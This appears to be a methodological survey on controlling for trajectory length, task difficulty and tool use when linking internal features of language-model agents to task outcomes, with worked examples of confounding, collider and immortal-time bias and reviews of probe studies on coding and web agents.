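# Controlling for trajectory length, task difficulty and tool use in agent interpretability studies

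## How agent studies link internal features to outcomes

Interpretability research on AI agents looks for quantities inside a language model that correlate with outcomes such as finishing a task, failing it, or breaking a rule along the way. These correlations are easy to find but hard to interpret, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which often also involve longer runs and more tool calls. Difficulty, length and tool use can all leave traces in the model's internal state. They are therefore nuisance variables, meaning that they are not the object of study but vary with it. Controlling for them means comparing runs so that these variables cannot produce the correlation on their own.

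### Agents, activations and features

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a code repository or a website. In each round, or turn, the model writes a message or an action, and outside software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. A trajectory, or run, is one attempt at a task, including all its messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open-weight models as coding agents on 1,231 software tasks, up to ten times per task, and collected 22,714 trajectories. The median trajectory took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

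For every token, each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running list, the residual stream. After layer 20, the residual stream is the original input plus everything the first 20 layers added. In the models of Silva and colleagues, it has 2,048 entries for each token.

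Nobody can interpret 2,048 activation values by eye, so researchers compute features from them. A feature is a quantity that they take to represent a concept, such as "this code is broken". A linear probe is the simplest way to get one. The researcher gathers activations h, labels each one yes or no (does the code currently pass its tests?), and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for yes and low for no. The direction w is the feature, and the score measures how strongly it is present.

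A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector h from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many of them at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z holds the strength of each dictionary entry, D(z) is the rebuilt vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and guess at a name for it. This name is a hypothesis about a direction already found, whereas a probe is trained to find a direction for a concept chosen in advance.

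The word "feature" can imply more than the data support. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker, purely geometric definition, in which a feature is a subspace and whether it means anything is an empirical question. The weaker definition is safer for agent data because most agent studies have not yet shown that their features meet the stronger one.

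### A young literature

In the position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues called interpretability work on agents "almost entirely absent from the literature". The work they found dealt with toy environments or static settings. They attributed this gap to the way agents fail. Existing tools handle surface-level failures reasonably well, such as a missing bracket in a command, because the error is visible in a few tokens. But if an agent is told to get statistics from espn.com and goes to Wikipedia, each action is well formed and the mistake lies in what the agent set out to do. Such trajectory-level failures build up over many turns, with no single token to inspect.

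That description soon became outdated. By November 2026 the same group, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, wrote only that such work remains limited, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). A textbook from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, already has a chapter on it. Much of the new work fits probes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcripts of failed runs and asked which step had gone wrong. On the shorter transcripts, Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, named the right step 14% of the time with the best prompt, while a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. The probed model was reading the transcript and was not the agent that had failed. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model working on a multi-step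 coding task explicitly represents its goal.

Fewer studies intervene on a model's internal state. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier probe-based work on tool-use errors as "strictly diagnostic" because it flags the error without changing the internal state. The November paper by Aghzal and colleagues also states that no interpretability benchmark for agents exists. This is slightly overstated, since *RealControlBench* (2026), from October, tests whether researchers can steer a model's decision to call a tool, ask for a missing argument or hold back. Its multi-turn part draws on 600 conversations. However, it measures control, while Aghzal and colleagues want a benchmark for the harder task of distinguishing a correct explanation of a failed run from a wrong one.

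### Three claims about a feature

In one case study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose actions on live websites from a list of what each page offered. An action counted as hallucinated if it was not on the list. About a third of the 2,071 actions met this definition. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished hallucinated from valid actions with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Even a good result like this can leave open many interpretations of the probe's direction.

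A study that links a feature to an outcome claims at least that the feature predicts the outcome, meaning that knowing the feature's value improves a guess about the outcome. A feature can do this without causing the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smokers have them. Prediction is enough for some purposes. An operator deciding which tasks to skip or give to a stronger model can use any reliable predictor, including one that only reflects task difficulty.

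A stronger claim is that the feature carries information about this particular run. If the same model attempts the same task ten times and fails four times, the feature should tend to be higher in those four. Deciding whether to stop a run halfway requires this information, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), because the task's difficulty could be known before the run began. A probe can predict success without any run-level information. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predict a model's success from activations at the end of the instructions, before the model starts its answer. Every attempt at an identical prompt starts from the same activations, so such a probe gives all ten attempts the same score and cannot distinguish the four that will fail.

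The third claim is causal. It is that the outcome would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Anyone who hopes to repair an agent through its internals, or to explain why it failed, relies on this claim. The direct test is to intervene on the feature, for instance by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations or subtracts it from them.

Whether a feature predicts failure is a separate question from whether it contributes to failure. For example, a feature that tracks error messages in tool results may well be more active in the failing runs of a task, so it helps predict which runs fail. Suppressing it would not fix the code, though, and might keep the agent from noticing the error. A feature that is equally active in every run can't predict which runs fail, but removing it could still reduce the failure rate.

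The web-agent probe clearly supports the first claim. The second is less certain because the prompt contains the page as well as the run's history, and the probe could have drawn on either. The invented elements were most often things like a search box, which an agent can invent only where the page has none, so a probe that detected only the kind of page would also beat chance. No probe score, however high, can establish the third claim. Barez and colleagues accept probes for showing that information is present, for triage and for suggesting hypotheses, but reject them as evidence that the model uses the information.

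*Claim Laundering* (2026) gets closer to the second claim through its design. Its probes predict whether an agent's last step took effect, in a condition where successful and unsuccessful states contain the same assertion of success. A classifier that had only learned to detect optimistic wording would fail in this condition, but the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. The paper warns that being able to decode information from a model does not show how the model uses it.

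Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. In their example, activations at some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Observation alone cannot rule this out. The first two claims both count as associations in this scheme, but agent studies need to distinguish them because many runs share a task and therefore resemble one another.

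### Measuring the link

AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The first failed run scores higher than all three successful runs, and the second scores higher than one and ties with another. That gives 4.5 out of 6 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their sizes, and on which runs are paired. When the runs come from many tasks, most pairs compare a failure on one task with a success on another.

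The same interpretation applies when the label is something other than failure. Silva and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.83 for probes that detect whether the current code passes its tests. They kept all runs of a task on one side of the split between training and test data, and the AUROC fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the labels. The shuffle test rules out a probe so flexible that it finds patterns in noise. It doesn't show whether the probes detect correct code or easy tasks, because shuffling removes the label's link to both. Splitting by task keeps the probes from relying on memorised tasks, but they can still recognise an unfamiliar task as easy.

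The risk ratio is the probability of an outcome when a feature is active divided by its probability when the feature is inactive. If runs fail 30% of the time when the feature is active and 15% when it is inactive, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no association. The measure suits features that are either active or not. For a continuous probe score, the analyst must first choose a threshold, and the ratio depends on that choice.

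### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a ratio of 2 reflects a causal effect depends on the other variables and their place in the causal chain. A confounder causes both the feature and the outcome. For example, a vague bug report may activate a feature that represents uncertainty and separately make the agent more likely to fix the wrong thing. The feature's activation and the error rate then rise together even if neither affects the other.

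A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects an outcome. For example, a confidence feature might lead a coding agent to skip the test suite and submit broken code as a result. The mediator is the number of test runs. An analyst who compared only trajectories with the same number of test runs would find no effect of confidence, because the comparison holds constant the variable through which confidence affects the code.

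A collider is a variable that two others cause, and selecting on it can distort the association between them. Suppose half of all runs have an active "suspicion" feature, half fail, and the two are unrelated. A monitor sends a run to human review if the feature is active or the run fails. Among the reviewed runs, half of those with the feature fail, but all of those without it fail, because a run without the feature is reviewed only if it fails. A researcher who studies only the reviewed runs finds a risk ratio of 0.5, so the feature seems to protect against failure. Trajectory length can take any of these roles, depending on the study.

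### A feature with no effect and a risk ratio of two

Bashir and colleagues open their primer with a study in which people without gum disease own more bookshelves. The finding repeats year after year in large, representative samples, but bookshelves don't improve gum health; wealth and education account for both. Task difficulty can similarly create a correlation between an agent's internal features and its outcomes.

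In a hypothetical study of 1,000 agent runs, half are on easy tasks and half on hard ones. An internal feature is active in 20% of the easy runs and 80% of the hard runs. Whether or not the feature is active, runs fail 20% of the time on easy tasks and 70% of the time on hard ones.

| Tasks | Failed, feature active | Failed, feature inactive | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.0 |
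| Hard | 280 of 400 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1.0 |
| All | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 2.0 |

Across all runs, failure is twice as common when the feature is active, but within each difficulty level the failure rate is the same whether or not it is active. The overall difference arises because four fifths of the runs with an active feature are on hard tasks, compared with one fifth of the other runs.

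Difficulty also confounds AUROC. If each run is scored 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not, the AUROC is 0.65 over all 1,000 runs but exactly 0.5 within each difficulty level. An operator without a better guide to difficulty could still use the feature to predict failures. But it doesn't help predict which runs of a given difficulty will fail, and switching it off everywhere would leave the overall failure rate at 45%.

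Even a million runs would give the same ratio of 2.0, with a narrower margin of error. A feature that actually doubled the risk of failure on every task could produce the same bottom row, 60% versus 30%, so no statistic computed from that row alone can distinguish the two cases.

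## Trajectory length as common cause, consequence and source of selection

Task difficulty was easy to handle in the example of the 1,000 runs because it is fixed before the agent starts. Length is harder to handle, and even the direction of its link with failure can change. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed trajectories were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones across three coding agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed trajectories were also longer for each of 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But when it compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful agents took more steps on average than unsuccessful ones (44.0 versus 39.6).

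Both results can be true. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, so pooling tasks makes longer runs look less successful. Holding the task fixed removes that effect but still lets the agent vary, and agents that solve more tasks may also work longer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) adds that shorter runs might succeed more often because the software around the model forces an early stop, searches efficiently, or allows few iterations.

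It helps to draw a causal diagram, with one point per variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Later events cannot affect earlier ones, so the order of events rules out many arrows. Because length keeps growing while the agent works, the diagram needs three points for it: the elapsed length when the researcher reads the feature, the final length when the run ends, and a yes-or-no variable for whether the run reached the turn in question.

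### Elapsed length

Elapsed length is a possible confounder because it affects both the feature and the outcome. It affects the feature because a longer input changes the activations, and it affects the outcome through the budget, since an agent that has used 90 of its 100 turns has only ten left.

The arrow to the feature is well supported. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recovered trajectory length from an agent's hidden states with an R² of up to 0.98. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the open-weight model Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they replayed scripted conversations to the model, within a few turns the direction ranked answers about the conversation's topic in reverse, with non-factual answers on the "factual"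 side. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been after the same number of turns. The accumulated content therefore moved the activations, and an analyst who adjusts for turn count adjusts only for a proxy for that content.

The effect of budget on outcome depends on the model. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small models attempt mathematics problems from scratch with budgets of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, leaving out problems that they solved almost at once. Ministral-3 solved 0%, 19%, 45% and 79% of the problems as the budget doubled three times, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%. These were single stretches of reasoning without tools, but work on robots also suggests that budget affects outcome. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restored saved moments from a robot model's failed runs and let it try again from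 there. It succeeded 0.2% of the time with fewer than 100 of its 520 steps left, and 18–23% of the time with 200 left. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to lack of time. But later moments in a failing run may also be worse places to start from, so Bulut's comparison is a cleaner test of the effect of budget.

Elapsed length confounds an analysis only if it varies between the readings. Suppose a feature only rises with the turn number. If a researcher mixes readings from turn 5 and turn 35, the high readings come from moments with little budget left, so the feature predicts failure. If the researcher reads every run at turn 10, the turn number is constant and can't produce a correlation between the feature and failure. Token counts can still differ, since one agent may have opened a huge file by then.

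### Final length

Final trajectory length is itself affected by other variables, including the agent's stopping rule. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 40 runs from each of three coding agents. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 iterations. Its failed runs averaged 40 iterations and its successful ones 22. AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch, without running tests, and its failed and successful runs had similar average lengths. The averages are rough because each agent had only about ten successes, but the contrast fits the stopping rules. For an agent like RepairAgent, final length is nearly a measure of whether the run succeeded.

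The feature can also affect final length through the agent's actions, which makes final length a mediator. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive action pairs were repeats, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. If a feature causes such repetition and the run fails because the repeats use up its turns, comparing only runs of equal final length hides a real effect.

Adjusting for length can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a feature makes the agent read more files but doesn't affect success. In a hypothetical set of 400 runs, 100 have the feature and succeed, 100 have it and fail, 100 lack it and succeed, and 100 lack it and fail. Extra reading and failure both make runs longer, so 10% of runs with neither the feature nor a failure are long, compared with 50% of runs with only one of them and 90% of runs with both.

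| Runs | Failed, feature active | Failed, feature inactive | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90 of 140 (64%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 0.77 |
| Short | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 140 (36%) | 0.47 |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.0 |

The feature looks protective in both groups, although it has no effect on failure. A long run without the feature is probably long because it failed, whereas a long run with the feature may be long because of the reading. Splitting the runs by difficulty showed that an apparent link was false, but splitting them by final length creates a false link because length is a collider.

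### Immortal time and features that are "ever active"

Epidemiologists call a version of this problem immortal time bias. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* re-examines a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had left hospital after treatment for the lung disease COPD. The study counted as users the 11,481 who filled a prescription for inhaled steroids within 90 days, and found a 29% lower death rate among them. But patients who died in the first week had little chance to fill a prescription and usually ended up among the non-users. The time before the prescription is called immortal because nobody who died during it could count as a user.

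Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, draw a causal diagram for whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Survival so far is a common cause of the prize and lifespan, because scientists must stay alive to win and being alive now affects when they die. Starting the clock for winners on the day of the award does not remove the arrow from survival to prize, so some bias remains.

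The bias can be large. *Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption* (2025) reanalysed data on 103 heart transplant candidates. The transplant coefficient is on a log scale, where negative values mean fewer deaths. It was −1.648 when the analysis ignored the date of the operation and 0.020 when it counted patients as untreated until that date. Data simulated with a true coefficient of 0.020 showed a bias of about the same size, so the difference was not due to chance.

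The counterpart in agent research is a feature that the researcher scores as "ever active" over a whole run. Suppose it fires at random in 2% of turns, regardless of what the agent is doing. The chance that it fires at least once in n turns is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for a 10-turn run and 64% for a 50-turn run. Suppose also that 100 successful runs stop after 10 turns and 100 failed runs last 50. The feature fires at least once in about 82 runs, of which 78% failed, compared with 31% of the other 118. The risk ratio is about 2.5, although the feature is pure noise. In the COPD study, long survival made the exposure look beneficial, whereas here the exposure looks harmful because the long runs are the failures. If an agent's failures were mostly early crashes, the same noise would look protective.

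Taking the maximum of a continuous score has the same fault. If the 60 readings from one 10-turn run and one 50-turn run are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The 50-turn run therefore has the higher maximum with probability 50/60, which gives the maximum an AUROC of 0.83 without any information about what went wrong. Real activations are similar from turn to turn, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues list the maximum over follow-up among the exposure definitions that cause immortal time bias in drug studies.

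Maxima are nonetheless common. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes the maximum, and the maximum of a rolling mean, among its ways of combining many scores into one. Rogers and colleagues scored each sparse autoencoder feature by its highest 40-step rolling mean in a run. Successful runs ended early, while failed ones continued to step 520. Of the 30 runs where feature 480 scored highest, 29 failed. Longer exposure could explain part of that, but not the result for feature 1578, whose top 30 runs included 28 successes, because taking the maximum favors the longer, failed runs. Rogers and colleagues treat the features as markers of the outcome, not causes. A plain mean does not rise just because a run has more turns, but if the feature drifts during the run, the mean of a long run will include more late values.

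*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well run length alone can detect robot failures. Failure detectors usually flag an episode if any step triggers an alarm, which means the episode's maximum score exceeds a threshold. Li, Fan and colleagues replaced the detector with a clock that only counts steps. On the PushT task, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for the published detector FIPER. They then ran 816 new episodes with one frozen robot model, changing only the rule for ending an episode. The clock scored 0.965 when episodes stopped at success and 0.500, which is chance, when episodes ran for a fixed number of steps.

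A clock raises an alarm in exactly the runs that last longer than its threshold, so its best possible score depends only on run lengths. Li and colleagues prove that this score is ½(1 + D), where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. If the largest gap is at step 30, when 80% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended, D is 0.7 and the best possible score is 0.85. The best possible score was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. They applied the formula only to robots, but it would work unchanged for a language-model agent and doesn't require activations.

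Their remedy is landmark analysis, a method from survival statistics. The analyst picks a step, keeps only the runs still going at that step, and uses only readings from before it. The clock then has the same value for every run of a task, so it scores exactly 0.5. FIPER did no better than chance on PushT at any landmark they tried, but it kept some signal on two other tasks, scoring 0.547 and 0.601 at a quarter of the maximum length.

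### Checkpoints at a fraction of the run

Final length can also enter an analysis through the choice of checkpoint. At the 25% mark, a predictor sees 3 turns of a 12-turn run but 10 turns of a 40-turn run, so the amount of text alone reveals how long the run will last. Nobody can place that checkpoint while the agent is still working, because the final length is not yet known.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak by rebuilding the predictor from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which condenses a transcript into moves between a small number of states. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.6297 at 25% of final length, but only 0.5658 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar number of turns to read, and 0.5710 at a fixed token count. Final length alone scored 0.6138, higher than the predictor at either fixed cutoff. The scores are apparently pooled over tasks, so length may have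 worked partly as a sign of difficulty. Even so, the 25% checkpoint remains flawed, because an operator would not know a run's final length while it was still in progress.

Other measures depend on the end of the run in less obvious ways. Two of the most heavily weighted features in *Automata from Agent Traces* are whether a run reached the point of submitting an answer and how erratic its second half was, which can't be identified until the run is over. *GRUET* (2026) averages an agent's uncertainty over the first or last few per cent of its turns, which requires knowing the total number of turns. This is legitimate for judging a finished answer, but it is a problem to treat the result as an early warning or as evidence that uncertainty in the opening turns led to the failure.

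### Runs that reach a given turn

Comparing runs at a fixed turn has its own problem, because runs keep dropping out. Of the 80,036 coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 79,929 were available at turn 2, 77,951 at turn 5, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20. Some of the missing runs had already succeeded, and in others the agent had given up or crashed, so the missing runs are not a random sample.

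Reaching turn 20 is a collider whenever both the feature and the task's difficulty prolong runs. Suppose a "confusion" feature is equally common on easy and hard tasks at the start. Among the runs that reach turn 20, those without the feature got there mostly because their tasks are hard, while those with it include many easy tasks that confusion prolonged. The feature is therefore associated with easier tasks in these runs and looks protective. Yang and colleagues similarly object that landmark analysis in medicine reduces the confounding from immortal time but introduces selection on survival, although this selection does no harm if the exposure has no effect on survival.

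Selection can also mimic change over time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines the claim that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute of work as a task goes on. Analysts had inferred this from curves of success against task length. Suppose an agent fails 50% of its remaining runs each hour on hard tasks and 10% on easy ones, and starts with equal numbers of both. The overall failure rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though the rate on each task stays constant. Zhao proves that many of the curves used for such claims are compatible with a constant or even rising failure rate within each task. Repeated runs of the same task and outcomes at a fixed checkpoint help distinguish these possibilities.

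Predictions may also appear to improve later in a run because the less predictable runs have already ended. In the coding runs, within-task AUROC, which compares only runs by the same model on the same task, rose from 0.517 at turn 2 to 0.599 at turn 10. To check whether the loss of shorter runs caused this rise, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that reached ten turns and scored them at every earlier checkpoint. AUROC still rose in this fixed set, from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10, which the loss of shorter runs cannot explain.

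The 0.509 applies only to runs that would go on to last ten turns, which an operator cannot identify at turn 1. The predictor also used transcripts, not activations. In separate work on activations, the same researchers saved memory by excluding runs above 16,000 tokens rather than truncating them. This keeps a run's final length from determining how much of it the probe receives, but it selects on length. For one model, it reduced the number of tasks with both successes and failures from 203 to 142.

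### Difficulty and tool use

Task difficulty affects the activations, the tool calls, the trajectory length and the outcome. Nothing that happens during a run affects difficulty, so adjusting for it cannot remove an effect of the feature. But difficulty can be mismeasured. *Beyond Resolution Rates* lists 12 tasks that human annotators expected to take under an hour and whose correct fix changes at most ten lines, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. Adjusting for the human labels would leave much of the confounding in place. Difficulty also depends on the model. Bulut sorted 89 problems by how each of two models performed on them, and only 42 fell into the same broad category for both.

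Failure rates from repeated runs measure difficulty better, provided the run under study is excluded. The length a task demands also belongs here, because it is part of the assignment. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and each time found lower accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop.

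Tool use changes during the run, and it is both an effect of the agent's earlier state and a cause of its later state. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled how each tool result related to the next action, and in RepairAgent and OpenHands the result directly triggered that action about 64% of the time. In the earlier example, test runs were the mediator between a confidence feature and broken code. They can also confound a feature read later. If the tests fail, the error message raises an "error" feature on the next turn and is also a sign that the run is going badly. For a feature that acts throughout the run, test runs are both mediator and confounder, and ordinary adjustment cannot handle both roles. Epidemiologists use methods such as the g-formula for confounders that change over time.

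Total tool counts can also mislead, because a longer run has room for more calls. The mix of calls also changes during a run. OpenHands spent half of the first fifth of its runs exploring and searching, and three quarters of the last fifth writing fixes, reproducing bugs and running tests. Counting calls within a fixed window avoids these problems. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code solved fewer tasks (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 19 agents). That correlation may reflect differences in ability between agents, but run length did not produce it.

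### Choosing the version to adjust for

Yang and colleagues advise medical researchers to start follow-up at the same moment that a patient becomes eligible and the researcher assigns the exposure. This suggests that agent researchers should choose the turn k at which to read the feature before looking at any outcomes, use no readings from later turns, and adjust only for confounders whose values were already fixed by turn k.

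| Variable | Adjust for | Do not adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Turns and tokens before the reading | Final length; percentage of the run completed |
| Difficulty | Failure rate in the model's other runs of the task; length the task demands | A failure rate that includes the run itself |
| Tool use | Calls and results before the reading | Total calls; a tool's share of the whole run |

Only runs that reached turn k have a reading there, so the analyst cannot adjust for whether a run reached it. The analyst should instead report how many runs of each outcome ended before turn k, along with the stopping rule and any cap on length, and repeat comparisons between turns on a fixed set of runs. Variables treated as occurring before the reading must occur before the first turn it covers. If the feature is an average over turns 1 to 10, a tool call at turn 6 falls inside that window, and the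 analyst should either shorten the window or use a method for confounders that change over time.

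## Studies that predict outcomes by pooling runs from many tasks

Most studies of agent internals combine runs from many tasks and measure how well a feature separates good outcomes from bad ones. The usual measure is pooled AUROC, which compares failed and successful runs regardless of task. Several of these studies report strong predictions, some with immediate practical uses. But task difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC, and the studies vary in how far they rule out trajectory length and tool use as explanations.

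### Whether the current code is correct

The coding study by Silva and colleagues is the largest. They ran two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 500 tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and 731 from SWE-Bench Pro, with a limit of 100 steps per run. They recorded the residual stream at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 for every fifth token the agents wrote, which gave 22.4 million activation vectors.

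Their labels describe the program at each moment, not the final outcome of the run. After every edit, they tested the new version and recorded whether it parsed, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than the original code, and whether it broke a previously passing test. Each label applies until the next edit. The table gives the AUROC of the best layer for each property.

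| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The middle layers usually gave the best results. For Qwen on Verified, the AUROC for passing all tests was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40. The probes also transferred between benchmarks. Qwen's probe for passing all tests scored 0.78 on Verified after training on Pro, and 0.77 on Pro after training on Verified, so it is unlikely to depend on quirks of one benchmark.

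The parsing probe looks more superficial. For Laguna on Pro, it scored 0.76 at layer 1, close to its best score of 0.78, although the first layer has done very little processing. SWE-Bench Pro mixes several programming languages, so the probe may partly detect the language. Its score fell to about chance on Verified, whose code is in Python. Silva and colleagues attribute that failure to the benchmark, because more than 92% of the code there is labeled as parsing.

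Splitting by task and shuffling the labels did not control for task difficulty or for how far the run had progressed. The second is a particular concern because every reading before the agent's first edit is labelled negative. Until that edit, the code cannot fail fewer tests than it did at the start, and it should not pass all of them, since each task begins with something to fix.

In a hypothetical set of 100 readings, 40 come before the first edit and are all negative. Of the other 60, 30 come from correct code and are positive, and 30 are negative. A score that is 0 before the first edit and 1 after it ranks each positive reading above the 40 early negative ones and level with the other 30 negative ones. Its AUROC is 0.79, although it contains no information about the quality of any edit.

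The real figure depends on how early the agents edited. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recovered trajectory length accurately from hidden states, so those states contain the necessary information. The probes may well detect correct code too, but the AUROC of 0.83 does not show how much of their success comes from that. A stricter test would use only readings after the first edit and compare runs of the same task, as a later reanalysis of these trajectories does in part.

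### The state of the code many steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the code's state k steps after the reading, with a separate probe for each k from 0 to 50. For Laguna on Verified, the AUROC for passing all tests fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to about 0.55 at k = 25, then levelled off at about 0.52. On Pro, it fell from about 0.82 to about 0.65 over the same range, then levelled off at about 0.60. They call this range of roughly 25 steps the agent's "latent programming horizon" and interpret it as evidence that the model represents programs it has not yet written.

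Comparing values of k requires care because some readings have no program 50 steps later. A reading at step 30 of a 60-step run has a program 20 steps later but none 50 steps later. If each probe used every reading available to it, the k = 0 probe would cover whole runs of any length, while the k = 50 probe would cover only the early parts of long runs. A drop in AUROC might then reflect the change of sample. Silva and colleagues avoided this by removing the last 50 steps of every run for all values of k, so every probe used the same readings.

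The drawback is that runs are selected by their final length. Only 12,183 of the 22,714 runs reached 50 steps, and long runs are more often failures. The same decline appeared in a second analysis, which was limited to 15 steps ahead and kept 90–99% of the runs. The selection therefore does not explain the shape of the curve, at least over the first 15 steps.

The interpretation is less secure than the sampling. A label lasts until the next edit, so the code's state 15 steps ahead is often the same as its present state. Suppose an agent edits at steps 20 and 45. With k = 15, a probe applied at step 25 has to predict the state of the program at step 40, which is still the version from step 20. A probe that only detects the current state would be correct. Such cases must be common, since the median run had 52 steps and two edits. They would also make accuracy decline gradually as k increases,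 because a longer interval is more likely to contain an edit.

The reported scores combine readings with and without an intervening edit. Scoring only the readings with an intervening edit would test more directly whether the model anticipates its own changes. The plateau is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the probe detects task difficulty. Difficulty does not change during a run, so such a probe keeps some predictive power however far ahead it predicts.

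Silva and colleagues make no causal claim. They state that their probes show what information the activations contain, not whether the agent uses it.

### Stopping runs that will probably fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to save computing power by stopping runs early if they were going to fail. They tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent follows recipes to craft an item, and in WebShop it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a request. Each model made 800 runs in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

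Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression probe for each round to predict whether the run would eventually fail. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the agent's action, from one fixed layer per model (layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 for Llama and 28 for Qwen3). They tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on. In TextCraft, the AUROC after round 1 was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3. Prediction took more rounds in WebShop, where Qwen3's AUROC rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3, and Llama's probe became informative only after round 2.

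Ruan and colleagues turned the scores into a stopping rule by checking each run after each of the first six rounds and aborting it if its score exceeded that round's threshold. The rule had to preserve recall, the share of eventually successful runs that pass every check. Recall can fall with each added check. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs together pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of thresholds for the six rounds on a separate set of tasks and chose the one that saved the most tokens at the required recall.

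At a 90% recall target, the rule saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. The 60.2% was for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, where the best single check saved 40.1%. Successes were scarcer and savings smaller in a third environment, the household simulator ALFWorld. The rule saved 10.7% there for Qwen-2.5-7B at a 95% recall target, although the early AUROC was still 0.815.

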